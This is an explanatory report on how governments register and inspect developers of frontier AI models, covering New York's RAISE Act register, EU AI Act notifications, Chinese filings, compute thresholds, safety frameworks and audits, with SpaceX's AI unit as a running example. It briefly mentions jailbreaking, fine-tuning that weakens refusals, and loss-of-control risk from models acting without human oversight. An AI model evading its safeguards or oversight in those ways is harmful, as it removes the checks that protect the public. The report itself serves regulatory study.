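# Registration and Inspection of Powerful AI in Industrial and Aerospace Firms

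## What is registered, what is inspected, and by whom

Registration and inspection are ordinary tools of safety regulation. Governments register an activity by requiring the people who do it to identify themselves and file information about it, and they inspect it by sending someone to see how it is done. Aviation authorities, for example, keep registers of aircraft, approve designs and inspect factories. Since 2023, legislators in the United States and the European Union have started to apply some of the same tools to the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

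Some rules apply to companies that train general-purpose models, which can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft contracts, and which thousands of other firms may build into their own products. Other rules apply to finished products that contain AI, such as aircraft, factory robots and the control systems of chemical plants. An authority that approves aircraft can ask whether a design is safe to fly, but one that oversees a developer has no single use to assess, so it has to ask how the company tests its models, guards them against theft and decides to release them. It also has to ask early. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that serious risks can emerge while a company is still developing a model, before anyone installs it in a safety-critical product.

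### The basic terms

Everyday usage blurs several of the terms that these laws depend on.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | A general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability. US state laws draw the line at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. | Grok, the model that SpaceX trains |
| Safety framework | A developer's written protocol for testing its models for severe risks, and for what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold | A developer commits to hold back any model that could guide a novice through making a biological weapon |
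| Registration | A duty to identify oneself or one's system to an authority and file set information, without needing its permission to proceed | A developer files its name and contact details with a state office and goes on training |
| Licensing | A rule that an activity may not begin until an authority approves it | SpaceX may not launch a rocket until the Federal Aviation Administration grants a licence |
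| Certification | A formal finding, by an authority or an approved body, that a product or organisation meets a stated standard | An aviation authority finds that an airliner's design meets its airworthiness rules |
| Inspection | Examination of a firm's premises, records, staff and practices by people with authority to do so | An official visits an aircraft factory, reads the test records and questions the people who signed them |
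| Model evaluation | A test of what a model can do or tends to do | Testers set a model loose on a simulated company network and record how far it breaks in |
| Audit | A check of a firm's claims or practices by a private organisation, which the firm hires or an authority assigns | An outside firm compares a developer's testing logs with the promises in its safety framework |

Registration and licensing can involve much the same paperwork, but only licensing requires the authority's approval before a developer proceeds. A registered developer may carry on unless the authority finds grounds to stop it.

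Model evaluations and inspections can produce opposite results for the same company. A model may pass every test while the firm keeps its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on a badly guarded server, which testers who only question the model would never discover. Audits also differ in the standard they apply. A compliance check tests whether the firm follows its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass for years. An adequacy check tests whether the framework itself is good enough, judged against a standard the firm did not write.

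### Where to draw the line around developers

The threshold of 10^26 operations is a proxy for danger, used because developers can count the operations needed to train a model, but nobody can reliably measure in advance what the model will be able to do. California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 was the best-known early attempt to legislate on this basis. It would have required developers of models above the threshold to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Critics objected that falling computing costs would soon bring ordinary models under the bill, so legislators added a second test, a training cost of at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

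In the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that gets better results by using more computation on each answer. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet it would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. They also doubt that anyone can count training computation cleanly, since it is unclear whether the total includes the computation used to produce artificial training data, or a run that failed halfway and restarted. Two states could count differently and so disagree about whether the same model is covered, and a developer close to the threshold has a strong incentive to choose the count that leaves its model uncovered.

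Ball and Ramakrishnan would have legislators regulate the company rather than particular models. A firm could come under the rules because of its total yearly spending on AI research or computing, and the rules would then cover everything it does, including how it handles secret algorithms and whether it watches for sabotage by its own staff. They accept that such a regime could still include requirements on particular models.

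California and New York combine a compute test with a revenue test. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model, and its maker is a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if the company's annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The revenue test has its own gap, since a well-funded laboratory with little revenue could train a dangerous model and still owe only the lighter duties.

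### SpaceX, a rocket company that trains frontier models

Both kinds of regulation matter for SpaceX, while for most firms only one matters much. SpaceX builds and launches rockets, runs the Starlink satellite internet service, and now trains Grok. It got its AI business by acquiring xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had bought the social network X in March 2025. The acquisition of xAI took effect on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public.

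The AI unit has since changed its name twice. It became SpaceXAI in July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). In October Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump ordered a switch from "AI" to "super intelligence", according to *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump's AI order* (Constantin, 2026). Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), Grok's users contract with SpaceXAI LLC, a Nevada company with its main office in Austin, Texas. A regulator needs these details before it can send anyone a notice or a fine, which is one modest reason to have a register.

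The merger also affects the size test, because California adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own. Income from rocket launches and Starlink subscriptions therefore helps qualify Grok's developer as large.

SpaceX's prospectus describes its exposure to the two systems separately. On the rocket side, it warns investors that repeated failures could lead regulators to delay, condition or deny the licences it needs for future launches. On the AI side, it names the EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws as examples of a growing body of rules that could raise its costs, delay or halt the deployment of new systems, or force it to modify or withdraw features. A launch regulator can withhold a licence before a rocket flies. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) covers the model's September release, which nobody in California had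 to approve. An authority with concerns about that model would have to act against a product already in use.

Each system also leaves out most of what the other covers. The officials who license launches care about guidance software and falling debris, and have no particular reason to ask whether Grok could help someone build a weapon. The state AI laws address severe risks from general-purpose models, not rocket software. If SpaceX engineers used Grok to write flight code, the launch regulator would review the quality of that code but would probably see very little of the model. The company's plan to put AI computing hardware in orbit would link the two businesses more closely, since all of that hardware has to go up on licensed launches.

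Suppose a landing-gear maker pays for access to another company's model and adapts it to read maintenance records and flag worn parts. The firm has not trained a frontier model, so California does not require it to have a safety framework unless it retrains the model so heavily that it becomes a developer itself. The aviation authority remains responsible for whatever the firm puts on an aircraft. But the firm cannot see how the developer trained the model or any test results the developer kept private, and an inspector who visits the factory will not find those records there either. A flaw in the underlying model could appear in hundreds of such products at once, each inspected by a different authority. This is the practical argument for overseeing the developer as well as the product.

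### From proposals to law

Anderljung and colleagues set out much of the agenda in July 2023. They included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy researchers, though the co-authors did not necessarily agree with every claim. They saw three difficulties with frontier models: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models spread. Meta's LLaMA was a recent example of the third. Meta offered the model's weights to researchers who applied in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites.

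The group proposed that experts from industry, universities and civil society write safety standards. Regulators would learn who was developing what through registration and reporting. A supervisory authority could then demand information, investigate on site, require audits and impose penalties. The group also considered licensing, which is already used in air travel, power generation, drugs and banking. They thought a licence to release a model might not be enough, because before release a thief could steal the model or the company could use it internally for months, so they considered licences for development too. But they wrote that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, and that licensing would be warranted only for the most dangerous activities, where other approaches looked inadequate.

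The United States started with reporting. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their training runs, protections for model weights, and safety test results to the Commerce Department. The order did not create inspectors or licences. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The state laws now use the same threshold.

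Meanwhile, developers were writing their own rules. Anthropic published an early safety framework in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies, including xAI, promised to publish theirs. Proposals for legislation covered similar ground. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), for example, lists security measures and risk assessments, including tests for dangerous capabilities, among the duties a government could impose. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025. They found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of these practices into law.

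California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Since January 2026, it has legally required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, which was previously voluntary. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which in its current form includes a register of large frontier developers. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. None of these laws requires a developer to obtain a licence before releasing a model. Their effects depend heavily on how officials carry them out, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices about implementation will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

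### Why publication was not enough

A published framework describes what a company intends to do. Checking whether the company did it requires test logs, server settings and meeting minutes, which outsiders do not see.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give two main reasons why more publication would not close the gap. First, many of the relevant facts are confidential, often for good reason. A full account of how a company protects its model weights, for example, would help anyone trying to steal them. Even the facts a company could release may mean little without an expert to interpret them. Second, the company is reporting on itself. It picks the tests and writes up the results, and readers cannot tell whether it has softened or left out a bad finding.

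Outside testing has been of limited help. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments use only public information and products that anyone can buy. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence when the work is done, what the assessors examine and whether the results are published. Assessors also learn little from model tests about internal use before release, information security or how managers make decisions. The group therefore wants auditors to examine governance records and training processes and interview staff, as well as test models.

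Several of these authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would presumably get more work if audits became routine. Their case against self-checking also relies on the record of other industries, which may be a poor guide to this one. Still, the comparison with company accounts is hard to dismiss, and SpaceX illustrates it. As a private company, SpaceX did not have to assess its internal financial controls to the standard that applies to listed firms. While preparing to list, it found deficiencies in those controls and told investors that it could not rule out a material weakness. From its second annual report onward, an independent accounting firm will have to attest to the controls.

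## Who must register and what they file

New York is setting up a register of the companies that train the largest AI models. California, whose law otherwise resembles New York's, has no such register. The European Union collects notifications about individual models and is preparing a database of high-risk AI systems. China requires filings for algorithms and chatbots that reach the public. An aerospace or industrial firm that adapts another company's model usually has nothing to file under these rules, though some uses, such as screening job applicants, would require a filing in the EU.

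### New York's register

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the Act closer to California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The register has its own section, section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, reproduced in full in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026).

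Only large frontier developers have to file. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so it may have to register months before the model is finished. Whether a developer is large depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of its affiliates, so one that first passes $500 million during 2027 becomes large in January 2028. A group could not easily avoid registering by splitting a training run between two subsidiaries, because the Act defines "person" to include people and firms acting in concert.

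The Act applies to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A company that trains a model in Texas and sells access to New Yorkers has to register, but apparently a company doesn't if it trains a model outside New York, keeps it for its own use, and has no staff or servers in the state. Accredited New York colleges are exempt for their academic research, as is Empire AI, a state-supported research computing consortium.

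Each developer files a disclosure statement, which must contain:

- its identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its owners;
- names and details for a first, second and third contact, the first of whom must handle inquiries from the state.

The ownership rules depend on whether the company's shares trade publicly. A privately held developer, or one with a privately held parent, must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it must list only owners of 50% or more, so a listed company with no such owner would have nobody to name. The state would therefore learn about a venture fund with 6% of a private laboratory but not about a foreign investor with 30% of a listed one, although securities filings would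 usually reveal that stake.

Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the frontier model changes ownership or anything material in the statement changes. SpaceX's AI unit changed its name twice in 2026, and each change would probably have required a new filing if the register had been running.

The required filings contain little information. The statute does not require a developer to list its models, estimate their training compute, say where it keeps the weights or attach its safety framework. The state can prescribe the form of the statement and require further information in it, and the Act's rulemaking section mentions sending safety frameworks to the office as one possible addition. A short form makes sense for the first year because it gives officials a list of firms and someone to call, but it will not help them much in deciding which firm to look at first.

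The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, keeps the register. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the office had just hired its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

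Registered developers also pay for the office. The department divides the whole cost of administering the Act among them in "pro rata shares", which the Act does not define. Equal shares would burden the smallest registrant most, while shares based on revenue would put most of the bill on companies such as Google, whose income comes largely from other businesses. Each firm that does not register raises the bill for the few that do, so registrants have a financial reason to want the others on the list. The department already funds its supervision of banks and insurers through similar charges.

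Section 1428 requires registration in the ordinary sense, although it is worded much like a licensing law. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share, but the section gives DIGIT no grounds for refusing a complete statement from a developer that has paid. A developer risks a penalty for each day it fails to file. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson declined to give specifics about action against firms that fail to file. DIGIT must publish the list of developers that have filed, without their contact details, so journalists and competitors will at least be able to notice a missing name.

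### Notifying the EU about a model

The EU's AI Act assigns duties based on the model instead of the company. It puts special duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

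A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will, and must include its compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the notice can be due before training ends. Developers plan their computing time before a large run, so they usually know well in advance that they will meet the threshold.

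In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gives two ways to estimate training computation. A developer can multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they reached, or it can base the estimate on the model's architecture, using the size of the model and the amount of training data. The AI Act's preamble also counts computation used to produce artificial training data, which settles one of the questions that Ball and Ramakrishnan raised about counting. New York's definition mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) but not artificial data.

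A model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider may argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, does not. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It can consider the model's benchmark performance, data and reach, and it presumes a large market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk.

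The filing to the Commission identifies a particular model and gives its size, possibly while the model is still being trained, whereas the filing to DIGIT identifies the company's owners and a contact person.

### The EU database of high-risk systems

The AI Act also sets up a database of finished AI systems, organised by use. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and courts and elections. Providers must register themselves and each high-risk system before putting it on the market. Their entries cover the system's purpose, a short account of its data and logic, the countries where it is available, and its instructions for use. Public authorities that use these systems must also register.

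Some entries will not be public. Police, migration and border systems, including biometric ones, go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can access. Providers of critical infrastructure systems register with national authorities instead. This category covers safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It could include a control system that keeps pressure safe in a city's gas network, but generally not a similar system inside a private chemical plant.

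Machinery is not on the Annex III list, so the database would not have included a factory robot in any case. The Act originally covered AI in machines through product safety law, but the Digital Omnibus on AI largely ended that coverage. The EU published this amending regulation on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that AI in products under the EU's Machinery Regulation no longer falls directly under the high-risk rules. Instead, the Commission will write AI requirements into the machinery rules.

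A provider must register in the database even if it concludes that its system, although used in a listed area, poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The Commission proposed removing this duty in the Omnibus, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Lawmakers kept the duty but simplified the form. That seems the better choice, since officials need some record of these providers to find any that have underestimated their systems' risk. The rules for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, so firms have about a year to decide whether their systems belong there.

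### China's filings

In China the duty to file depends on whether a service reaches the public. Since March 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has required filings from companies whose recommendation algorithms could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launch the company must submit its name, the kind of service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the description it plans to publish. It must then display the filing number it receives.

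Measures that took effect in August 2023 extended the duty to generative AI services with similar influence and added a security assessment. Under technical guidance from 2024, this takes far more work than filling in New York's form. A company assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, from incitement against the state to discrimination. Reviewers then test the model on at least 1,000 of them and must find at least 90% of the answers acceptable. The company also checks a sample of its training data for illegal content. Regulators can delay a launch over the results, so the filing for a public chatbot is much closer to a licence than its name suggests.

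A service that only calls a model already on file goes through a lighter registration with a provincial office. By the regulator's count, full filings rose from 302 generative AI services at the end of 2024 to just over 600 by November 2025, with about 300 more services in the lighter category. New York's list will be much shorter. The Chinese lists are long because they include modest customer-service bots. But a very large model that a company keeps for internal use need not appear on them, because the 2023 measures exempt organisations that do not offer their generative AI to the public in mainland China.

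### One model and two firms

A worked example shows where these lines fall. For the usual kind of language model, a good estimate of training compute is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

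Take a developer that trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

That is 20% above the American threshold and twelve times the European one. Now suppose an aerospace firm obtains the model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further, on 100 billion tokens of maintenance manuals, test reports and engineering drawings converted to text:

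6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^11) = 2.4 × 10^23 operations.

The firm has added 0.2% to the original computation.

In New York the fine-tuned model is a frontier model, because the definition counts the original training run along with later changes. But the aerospace firm is not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue, unless it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of its own. The penalty clause in section 1428 is loosely drafted and refers to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act does not define, but only large frontier developers have to file. California's definition of a frontier developer works the same way.

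Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here a third is 4 × 10^25 operations, and the firm would need to train on almost 17 trillion tokens to reach that. Developers often keep the original figure private. If the firm doesn't know it and the model has systemic risk, the guidelines instead use a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The firm's fine-tuning is still fourteen times too small to make it a provider.

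If the same firm had spent its 2.4 × 10^23 operations on training a language model from scratch, it could have become a provider, because the Commission treats 10^23 as the rough threshold for a general-purpose model. It would then have had to meet the basic documentation duties, but not the notification duty.

| Rule | The developer | The aerospace firm |
|---|---|---|
| New York register, from January 2027 | Files if revenue, with affiliates, is above $500 million | Nothing to file |
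| California | No register, but a large developer must publish a safety framework | Nothing to file |
| EU model notification | Notifies the Commission within two weeks of knowing it will pass 10^25 operations | Nothing to file |
| EU database, from December 2027 | No entry for the model itself | No entry for a maintenance assistant; an entry if the firm builds a tool to rank job applicants |
| China | Full filing before offering a chatbot to the public | Nothing to file for internal use |

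The American test sets a fixed compute threshold, whereas the European threshold is a third of the compute used to train the original model, so a heavier modification would reach them at different points. The aerospace firm would become a frontier developer in New York after training on about 42 trillion tokens, long after it had become a provider in the EU. If the original model took more than 3 × 10^26 operations to train, the order would reverse, because a third of that exceeds the American threshold. As models grow, the European test will allow modifiers to do more training before any duty applies. Orrick describes the one-third figure as an indicative criterion, which leaves the Commission some room to treat a smaller but consequential change differently.

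Light treatment of the aerospace firm is reasonable, since it did not create most of the model's abilities and could not document how the developer did. But fine-tuning on a small amount of data can weaken a model's refusals, so the amount of computation is a poor guide to whether the firm has made the model less safe. The developer's filings also do not list the firms that have built its model into their products. If the developer discovered a serious flaw, an aviation authority could not use New York's register or the Commission's list to identify which manufacturers to warn.

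### Choosing a threshold

Lawmakers have used training compute, revenue, spending and capability, sometimes in combination, to decide who comes under these rules. Revenue shows which companies can afford compliance staff, while a spending test would cover well-funded laboratories that a revenue test misses. Kilpatrick's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes how the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 combined the 10^26 compute threshold with thresholds for spending on each model and on all of a developer's training. The March amendments replaced the spending thresholds with the revenue test.

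That earlier text also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. A distilled model can keep much of the larger model's ability at a small fraction of the training cost. The current Act has no separate rule for distilled models.

Legislators care about capability, but it is an awkward trigger for registration because a company that had to register only after finding a dangerous ability would have a reason to test less. The EU partly avoids this problem by presuming that a model above a compute threshold has the capabilities that define its legal category, until someone shows otherwise.

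New York registers companies but uses the size of their models to decide which ones to register, so the choice between registering companies and registering models matters less than it may seem. A company register needs few updates. Officials can learn from a list of models when something new is coming, but developers now release so many versions that officials and companies would have to keep deciding which ones need a new entry. A regulator could reasonably want both, and New York could have both by adding a list of models to its disclosure form.

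The main objection to compute thresholds is that they measure how much computation goes into training a model, not what the model can do. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company. California's threshold would not capture its latest models at the time, although CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had found them much easier to hijack and jailbreak (talk out of their safety rules) than comparable American models. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one.

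This example is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the test results Carnegie cites show weak safeguards rather than superior ability, and a model that is easy to jailbreak is dangerous only if it can do something dangerous without its rules. The trend toward more efficient training is a stronger objection to computation thresholds. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, a developer could match the model in the worked example a year later with 6 × 10^25 operations, which is already below the American threshold. After four years it would need 7.5 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold too. Training totals also exclude the extra computation that models such as o1 use for each answer.

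Defenders of the thresholds can reply that a register does not need a precise measure of danger. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer fills in a short form and pays a share of DIGIT's costs. The developers that train the largest models also tend to reach new abilities first, so the threshold identifies the leaders reasonably well. This reply is convincing for registration but less so for the heavier duties that use the same threshold. It also does not address capable models below the threshold. A developer with no model above it files nothing and owes no safety framework.

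The EU can change its threshold more easily than the states can. The Commission can adjust it without new legislation and can designate individual models that fall below it. California's Department of Technology must report every year from 2027 on whether the definitions still fit, but the legislature would have to act on its advice. New York's DIGIT must report annually from 2028 and may recommend changes to the Act. Until the legislature adopted such a change, a developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a model that matched the leading ones could stay off the state's register.

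## Safety protocols that an inspector can check

Registration identifies the companies, but an inspector also needs a written standard to check how a company handles dangerous models. For now, that standard is mostly the developer's own safety framework. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow one, and New York will from January. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can show they have done so.

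The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), commits signatories to a framework and to a separate risk report on each model. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the whole code, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act, and can expect more requests for information.

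### What goes into a framework

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to cover ten topics in a document. The developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The document must also cover outside assessors, national and international standards, the security of model weights, safety incidents, internal governance, the risks of internal use, and how the developer updates the document.

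New York's legislators adopted the same list with slightly different wording. California requires developers to describe how they "approach" each topic, whereas New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle it. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls the two requirements identical, but Kodama and Chen read New York's as more demanding. The wording favours Kodama and Chen's reading, though nobody can test it until the Act takes effect. California has not settled how much detail its own law requires either, and Singer and colleagues list this among the choices the state faces in implementing it.

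| Matter | California and New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Weapons assistance, serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and loss of control, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and any other systemic risk the provider identifies |
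| Thresholds | The developer describes its own | Measurable risk tiers for each of the four named risks, including at least one that the model has not reached |
| Tests | The developer describes its approach and summarises the results at release | State-of-the-art tests, usually with independent outside evaluators as well |
| Safeguards and release | The developer reviews its safeguards as part of the decision | The provider goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, with a safety margin |
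| Model weights | The developer describes its security practices | Security must protect against insiders and a defined kind of outside attacker |
| Internal use | The framework covers it, and the state receives a summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months | The rule on acceptable risk also applies to development and internal use |
| Responsibility | "Internal governance practices" | Duties assigned at every level of management, including the board |
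| Changes | Yearly review; the developer publishes material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Yearly assessment; a changelog and version number; the AI Office sees the full text within five business days |

The difference over cyberattacks could matter to industrial firms. Suppose a criminal uses a model to break into a chemical plant's control system and directs the model at every step. The model has acted under human oversight, so the attack appears to fall outside the states' definition of catastrophic risk, however many people it kills. A signatory of the EU code would have to assess how much its model helps such a criminal.

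Thresholds depend on a baseline, which the state laws leave to the developer. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, quotes OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological risk. A model reaches it if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI moved the baseline to 2025, the same model would look less dangerous because it would be compared with better tools. Of the twelve companies' frameworks that METR compared, nine set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development.

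The code is much more specific than the state laws about the security of model weights. It describes an attack by a team comparable to ten experienced professionals, who start with no access to the company and spend several months and up to €1 million. A security tester could work from that description. The code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing them.

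Under the code, an inspector also has particular people to question. A company can meet its rules on responsibility by having a board committee oversee the risks, executives in charge of research or products manage them, and another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitor the work. The monitoring executive must not also run research or products. Internal auditors then report to the board on whether the arrangement is adequate. California and New York do not require a developer to give the job to any particular officer.

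### Following the framework and having a good one

Both states can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework, so the compliance check matters legally, but it doesn't give an inspector grounds to object that the framework is too weak. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the third state to regulate large AI developers and the first to require yearly independent audits. According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), the auditors will compare companies with their own standards, so the audits don't provide those grounds either. An earlier draft of California's law, described in the California State Assembly's *SB 53*, would have required yearly compliance audits from 2030, but the enacted law only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

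Compliance checks can favour the less careful firm. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished model evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its policy. An inspector applying today's state laws to such a promise would have to record a breach, while a competitor that had promised to test "periodically" could have waited a year without breaching its policy. An adequacy check might well favour Anthropic instead, since the company said its staff had used the extra days to improve the tests.

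The EU code calls for both kinds of check. At least once a year, signatories must assess whether their framework suits the risks of their models and whether they have followed it. Because signatories assess themselves, the AI Office has to decide how far to trust the results. The Office can apply an outside standard, because the code requires the framework to be "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. That standard changes as research advances, and a company and a regulator could easily disagree about what it requires.

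In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a firmer standard for the United States in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but a federal regulator would set minimum standards for those frameworks and revise the standards on a fixed cycle. The proposal, which is not binding, would cover developers that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training.

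Each framework would have to address five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive cyber capability;
- automated AI research and development;
- harmful manipulation;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

For each area, the developer would explain its tests and why they are sufficient, set thresholds based on the model's behaviour or test results, and say when it would notify federal authorities. It would also name an officer responsible for the framework and state the conditions for stopping development or deployment. Government examiners would check compliance and adequacy. ARI would let accredited private organisations take on some of the compliance work later, but the government would always judge adequacy.

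The regulator could raise the minimum standards but not lower them. It could still relax a particular technical requirement if safety research made it unnecessary, as long as the public kept at least the margin of safety set in the previous cycle. It could add to the five areas of risk but not drop any of them, because Congress would have written them into the statute.

A floor of this kind has three drawbacks. A regulator that cannot undo a mistake may set the floor low at first. There is no agreed unit for a margin of safety, so a developer that replaced one safeguard with another could argue for months about whether the margin had fallen. ARI would also let the regulator raise the floor when one company shows that a stronger measure is feasible, which gives companies a reason not to disclose such measures. This last problem seems manageable, since examiners would see many of the measures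 anyway. The first two are harder, but they are worth accepting to get an adequacy check, which the state laws lack.

### Turning a promise into a checklist

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic promises several protections for these models, including "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". These guards are separate AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers for dangerous content.

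METR quotes a much looser sentence from xAI's framework. It refers to thresholds, metrics and procedures that xAI "may utilize" to manage the safety of its models. An inspector could try to turn both statements into items to check.

| Item | Anthropic's classifiers | Procedures that xAI "may utilize" |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model reaches the weapons threshold | None |
| Responsible person | The promise names nobody, so the inspector asks who approves changes to the classifiers | None |
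| Deadline | Before the model goes on offer, and before each later change to the classifiers | None |
| Record that should exist | Dated results of the same attacks on the original and current classifiers, with the approval | None |
| Finding if it does not | The firm changed its classifiers and cannot show that they are still as robust | None possible |

The deadlines and records in the Anthropic column are inferences from the company's promise to always keep its classifiers at least as strong as the originals. It therefore has to compare them with the originals whenever it changes them, which requires saving a working copy of the originals. "Robust" has no fixed measure, so a company could choose attacks that its new classifiers happen to stop. An inspector could deal with this by asking the company to agree on the set of attacks before it runs the comparison.

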